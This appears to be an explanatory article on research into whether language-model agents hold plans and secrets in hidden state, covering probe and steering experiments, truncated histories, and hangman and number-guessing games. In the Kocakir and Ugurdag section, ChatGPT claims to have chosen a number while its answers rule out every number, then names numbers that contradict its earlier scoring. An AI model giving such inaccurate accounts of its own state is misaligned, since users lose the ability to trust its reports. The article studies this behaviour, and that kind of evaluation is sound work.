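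where a is the state with the plan exchange and b the state without it. The contrast is 0 if the two lists of numbers point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the contrast is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Because the actions are fixed, the two versions can't drift apart by doing different things.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the contrast averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan, 0.110 before the second, 0.060 before the third and 0.027 before the fifth. These figures come from 80 tasks, and the main comparison averages over 15 of the model's layers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the contrast fell from 0.382 before the first action to 0.068 before the second. All six types of ALFWorld task showed nearly the same decline, however long the plan was.

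The contrast was largest at layer 32 of 80 (40%) in the larger model and at layer 12 of 32 (38%) in the smaller one, close to the depths where vectors from written instructions work best. In a separate comparison on five tasks, the larger model's contrast rose from 0.031 at layer 8 to 0.184 at layer 32, then fell gradually to 0.044 at the top. That peak is far below the 80-task average, so the size of the contrast appears to depend on the set-up and is less informative than how the contrast changes from one action to the next.

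That change is also less dramatic than a fourfold fall suggests. If both lists are scaled to length 1, the distance between them satisfies

distance² = 2 × (1 − cos(a, b))

A contrast of 0.453 corresponds to a distance of about 0.95, and a contrast of 0.110 to about 0.47, so the distance only halves. In Xiang's experiment with different prompts before the same text, the difference between the states halved each time the text after the prompts grew about threefold. One action and its observation could easily make the text after the plan three times as long, so the plan may fade no faster than any other passage would.

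### A probe, and attempts to steer

Mehta and Datta also trained a linear probe to predict the contrast from the layer-32 state. On held-out tasks, its R² was 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a baseline that used only the number of actions since the plan. The baseline matters because a regression could also predict the step number from the same layer, with an R² of 0.978.

The state therefore contains some information about the contrast beyond the step count, but that information may not be the content of the plan. The probe predicts how much the two versions differ, so anything that affects the difference, such as the length of the omitted exchange, could improve its predictions.

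Steering provided no evidence that the model uses this information. Mehta and Datta added the direction that separates the two versions to the residual stream at layer 32 while the agent worked. At the lowest strength, the agent completed 56.0% of 150 runs, against 54.7% without steering (95% confidence interval for the change: −8.0 to +11.3 percentage points). Doubling or quadrupling the strength lowered success by 3.3 points. They also adjusted the attention heads in that layer separately, because some push along the direction and others against it. Success rose by 3.3 points at one strength and fell by 4.4 at twice that strength, but neither change was reliable.

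A reminder in the text didn't help either. On 30 tasks, the number of successes differed by at most one between an ordinary agent, an agent that got a reminder when the probe's prediction fell too low, and an agent that always replanned. Mehta and Datta first interpreted the null results as what they would expect if the agent looks its plan up in the context. But the results fit just as well if the plan has little effect on success in these tasks, in which case we couldn't tell from success whether the agent still has the plan.

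### Models that reason before each action

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B writes out its reasoning before it acts. At the first action its contrast was only 0.022, partly because the reasoning restates the plan. When Mehta and Datta replayed the conversation without the plan exchange, the reasoning still contained the plan. They then removed the earlier reasoning only from the version without the plan exchange, and the contrast rose to 0.058.

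Some of this increase may come from cutting long stretches of reasoning from only one version, which makes the two histories differ more in length and form, whatever the reasoning was about. Mehta and Datta applied the same procedure to the ordinary Llama model and found a change of only 4.8%, but that model writes no separate reasoning, so there was nothing to cut. In their revised paper, they call for symmetric controls, which would treat the reasoning the same way in both versions.

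The depth changed too. On the five shared tasks, the reasoning model's contrast was largest at layer 72 of 80 instead of layer 32.

With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's contrast rose rather than fell over time, from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 by the nineteenth. The experiment covered only 15 tasks, and the reason for the rise is unclear, but the result shows that the effect of a plan exchange does not always peak at once and then fade.

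### Why the claim changed

The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *Plans Don't Persist*. Its central claim was that ordinary agents depend on the plan staying in the context and do not carry it forward as a persistent state. The October revision has a new title and makes the narrower claim that replay pairing measures "sensitivity to retaining an exchange, not isolated plan content or later ...".

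The original claim was about what happens to a plan after its text is removed, but neither version of the conversation removes any text, since one includes the plan throughout and the other never includes it. In the second version, the model had no chance to form a digest of the plan or relay it, so its states can't show whether such a copy would have lasted.

The fall in contrast also fits badly with the explanation in the June version. The plan was still in the context at the second action, and the model could re-read it as easily as at the first. If frequent re-reading kept the plan active, the contrast should have stayed high. A falling contrast is therefore no better evidence for re-reading than for storage. The contrast may have fallen only because the plan mattered less for choosing the second action, or because the model could already infer what to do next from the recent actions.

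Another problem is that the two versions differ in length and structure. At the first action, one version has just ended with an exchange about a plan, while the other goes straight from the task to the action. After one action and observation, both end with identical text, so the states at the last token would probably become more alike even if the omitted exchange had been unrelated to the plan. The comparison had no control that replaced the plan with an unrelated exchange of the same length, which would have shown how much of the contrast depends on the plan's content.

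The agent's later replies can also restate the plan. Each reply includes a thought as well as an action, and a thought such as "Now I need to heat the tomato" reveals much of the plan even when the plan has been left out of the text. This lowers the contrast between the two versions, even if the model still holds the whole plan in the version that includes it.

The June version also drew support from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, where the contrast fell 12.4-fold in a single step. The revised abstract leaves this result out. Mehta and Datta suggest that the contrast falls faster on HotpotQA than on ALFWorld because the Wikipedia passages have little to do with the plan, whereas ALFWorld's observations are directly relevant to it. If so, the speed of the decline depends partly on what the agent reads after making its plan.

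### Cutting the agent's history

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta removed text from the conversation while Llama 3.1 70B was working. They ran 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies, with a limit of 20 steps.

| What the model sees at each step | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan always kept | 20.7% |
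| The same, with the plan restored when the probe calls for it | 24.7% |

Cutting the history lowered the score by 34.7 points, and keeping the plan recovered none of that loss, although a modest benefit is possible (95% confidence interval −10.7 to +8.0 points). The probe restored the plan about six times per run, also without a clear gain. This does not support the June version's interpretation of the drop as the loss its decay curve had predicted.

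Most of the loss must come from removing the rest of the history. An agent that can see only its last four messages may not know which cupboards it has already searched or where it saw the tomato. A plan written before the search began doesn't contain that information. Mehta and Datta now recommend preserving the broader state of the task instead of the plan alone.

The test can't isolate the plan's effect, because no agent had the full history with only the plan removed. It also couldn't have detected a copy of the plan stored in the later states, because the program sent the model only the shortened text at every step, and this removed any such copy.

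### The missing experiment

In a direct test, both runs would contain the plan and a filler exchange of the same length and form, such as a plan for an unrelated task. The agent would take the same few actions in each run. The experimenter would then delete the plan's cached states in one run and the filler's in the other, leaving all later states and their position numbers unchanged.

Both runs would lose the same amount of text, so a difference between them would come from losing the plan. If the agent still followed the plan after the deletion, either the later states must contain it or it must be possible to infer it from the later text. Recomputing the later states from the remaining text would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent stopped following the plan only after the recomputation, it must have relied on a copy in the states.

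The plan would also need to include a detail that can't be inferred from the task or the actions, such as which of two equally suitable shelves to use at the end. Otherwise, an agent that had lost the plan could work out the same steps again.

| | Replay pairing | Cut history | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the plan? | The model in one version only | The agent, in its early steps | The agent in both runs |
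| What is lost during the task? | Nothing | Nearly all earlier messages | The plan in one run, filler in the other |
| Do states computed after reading the plan survive its removal? | Nothing is removed | No | Yes |
| Can it detect a relayed copy? | No | No | Yes |

DeLise and Cromelin's test with a secret code used much the same logic, but carrying out a plan over a series of actions may require much more detail than picking a code from four options.

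### Secrets that no one wrote down

Other researchers have tested chatbots on games that require the host to keep a secret. In hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters the player guesses. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four open models host the game. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far.

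A consistent host should confirm the word it reveals and reject the other candidates. When the models saw only the visible conversation, they did this in 2% to 12% of games. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and was consistent in 2% to 26% of games. Some models rejected every candidate, including the one they had named in the other branch, while others confirmed several.

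Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a host with no private memory can't play properly. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the word could be "planet" or "puzzle". If the player asks for an "a", the right answer is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle". A host that has only the visible conversation has a single probability of saying yes, written as

P(yes | visible conversation, "Is there an a?")

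The probability is the same for both words, so it can't be 1 for one and 0 for the other.

The argument assumes that different games with the same visible conversation can have different secrets. It would not apply to a model that always chose "planet", because the model could work out the same word again at every turn. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and the 20-billion-parameter version favoured "python". Some of the few consistent games may therefore come from a strong preference rather than memory.

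#### Five games against ChatGPT

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) tested ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. They asked it to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and score their guesses. A score of +1−2 means that one digit is in the right place and two more are in the number but in the wrong place. Since the first digit can't be zero, there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check which ones remain after each answer.

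ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number in all five games, but by the fourth to seventh guess its answers had ruled out every possible number. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT gave a score of +2 instead of +5. When asked for its number at the end, it gave a number in four games, each of which contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

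For comparison, Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts that had no secret. By the fifth guess, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games, and one that took them into account on 95% of turns had still done so in 12%. ChatGPT's results best matched a host that took its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, although five games give only a rough estimate.

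Contradictions alone don't prove that there was no number, because a host with a number may still score guesses wrongly. Repeating the games with a number supplied in a hidden message would have measured how often ChatGPT does this. The games were also all played in Turkish, on one account and on one day.

Consistent play also doesn't prove that a secret exists. A host without a fixed number could answer each guess by drawing a random number from those still possible and scoring the guess against it. It would never contradict itself, even though its number would not be settled until its last few answers. In the simulations, its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a fixed number.

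#### Probabilities that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a check that doesn't require a long game. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate copies of the conversation whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. For an honest host with one fixed number in each game,

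P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For most models, the sum was close to zero because they nearly always answered no. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, close to the right total. But its sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the close result was probably a coincidence.

In their second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose only to 27.5% when the researchers named the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings. Many of the contradictions therefore came from mistakes in comparing objects rather than from the lack of a secret.

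#### The same secret, written and unwritten

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compared secrets left out of the text with secrets stated in it, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later for its choice, the model gave answers spread over all ten options. When the context instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

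In a third condition, the model picked an option by sampling, and its pick was added to the conversation. The model then stuck to that pick in about 99% of cases, so the models could keep a secret reliably once it was written in the text.

Given the same text, a model's layers always compute the same states. The only randomness is in sampling the next token from the model's probabilities. After "DONE", every run has the same text and therefore the same states. If one run later answers 3 and another answers 7, the difference must come from sampling during that later answer.

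For the same reason, as Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, the cache can't contain a random choice that no token records.

A model can still sometimes hold information about text it hasn't yet written. At the line break of a couplet, Gemma-3-27B holds information about a rhyme that it will write several tokens later. The first line determines the rhyme, so the model can compute it from the text. A model could in principle also compute a particular secret number from the request and read it back later, but the spread of answers in Shkolnikov's test suggests that these two models did not.

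### When hidden reasoning holds the secret

Many newer models write reasoning that the user doesn't see. The model processes this reasoning like any other text, with tokens and cached states. If it writes "The word is planet" there, the secret is now in the text, and the model can attend to it whether or not the user can see it.

Consistency depends on whether the program keeps the model's reasoning for later turns. When Baldelli and colleagues repeated hangman with all the earlier reasoning left in the context, consistency rose from 2–12% to 82–98%. Keeping short private notes also worked. In the best version, a separate step updated the notes after each turn, and the models were consistent in 76% to 100% of hangman games with about a tenth as much extra text. Commercial-style memory systems that store facts from the visible conversation scored no more than 14%. They saved the letters the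 player had guessed but not the secret word, because it had not appeared in the visible conversation.

The hidden-illness game was harder. Qwen3-32B stayed at 16% when its reasoning was kept in the context and reached at most 20% with private notes. Having the secret in the context is therefore not always enough, because the model also has to use it correctly and avoid giving it away.

Kocakir and Ugurdag describe services that discard reasoning after each turn and newer ones that can keep it, and they note that newer Claude models keep it by default. OpenAI doesn't document whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps or discards it.

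Discarding a model's earlier reasoning can lead it to change its secret partway through a game. Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host hangman in November 2025, and the secret word in its reasoning summary was "GALAXY". When the player asked for an "A" on the next turn, the word in Gemini's new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and it answered that there was no "A".

This test can't show that the visible reply held no trace of "GALAXY", though it resembles the missing experiment in that the model had written a word and then lost it. Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that a service can reuse cached states only if all the text before them is unchanged. Removing the reasoning changes the text before the reply, so the service has to recompute the reply's states without the word. Any copy relayed into the old states would be lost, as it would be when an agent's history is cut.

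Written reasoning can also make a model look as if it has kept a secret. Huang and colleagues based their third test on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to repeat, move and discard some of them. If it does everything correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials, and most models were near zero. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 trials.

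The trick works for any four numbers, though, so a model can wait until the final question, make up four numbers in its reasoning and carry out all the steps at once. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score shows that it can do the steps in writing, but it may not have kept any numbers from the first turn.

### An unwritten secret is not a forgotten instruction

Huang and colleagues conclude that models lack a persistent hidden state, and they suggest that this explains why agents drift from their goals. The explanation doesn't follow from their games. An agent's goal is normally in its prompt, and the states computed from it stay in the cache unless the program removes them. In the games, no token specified the secret, so the model couldn't recover it by attending to earlier text.

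The two failures also need different remedies. Xiang found that when a model stops answering in French, strengthening its attention to the instruction can make it answer in French again. Strengthening attention to "think of a number" can't produce a number that was never chosen, so the host needs a place to write one down. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having a program outside the model pick the number, publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, and score the guesses. The player can later use the fingerprint to check that the number never changed.

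When the system prompt contains "The secret word is planet. Never reveal it", a game of hangman tests how the model uses a written instruction. The model can re-read the word at every turn, or use a summary or relayed copy of it. If it then denies that the word contains an "a", it has failed to retrieve the word or to use it correctly. If the model hosts the game without ever writing a word down, the same denial isn't forgetting, because there is no written word to retrieve.
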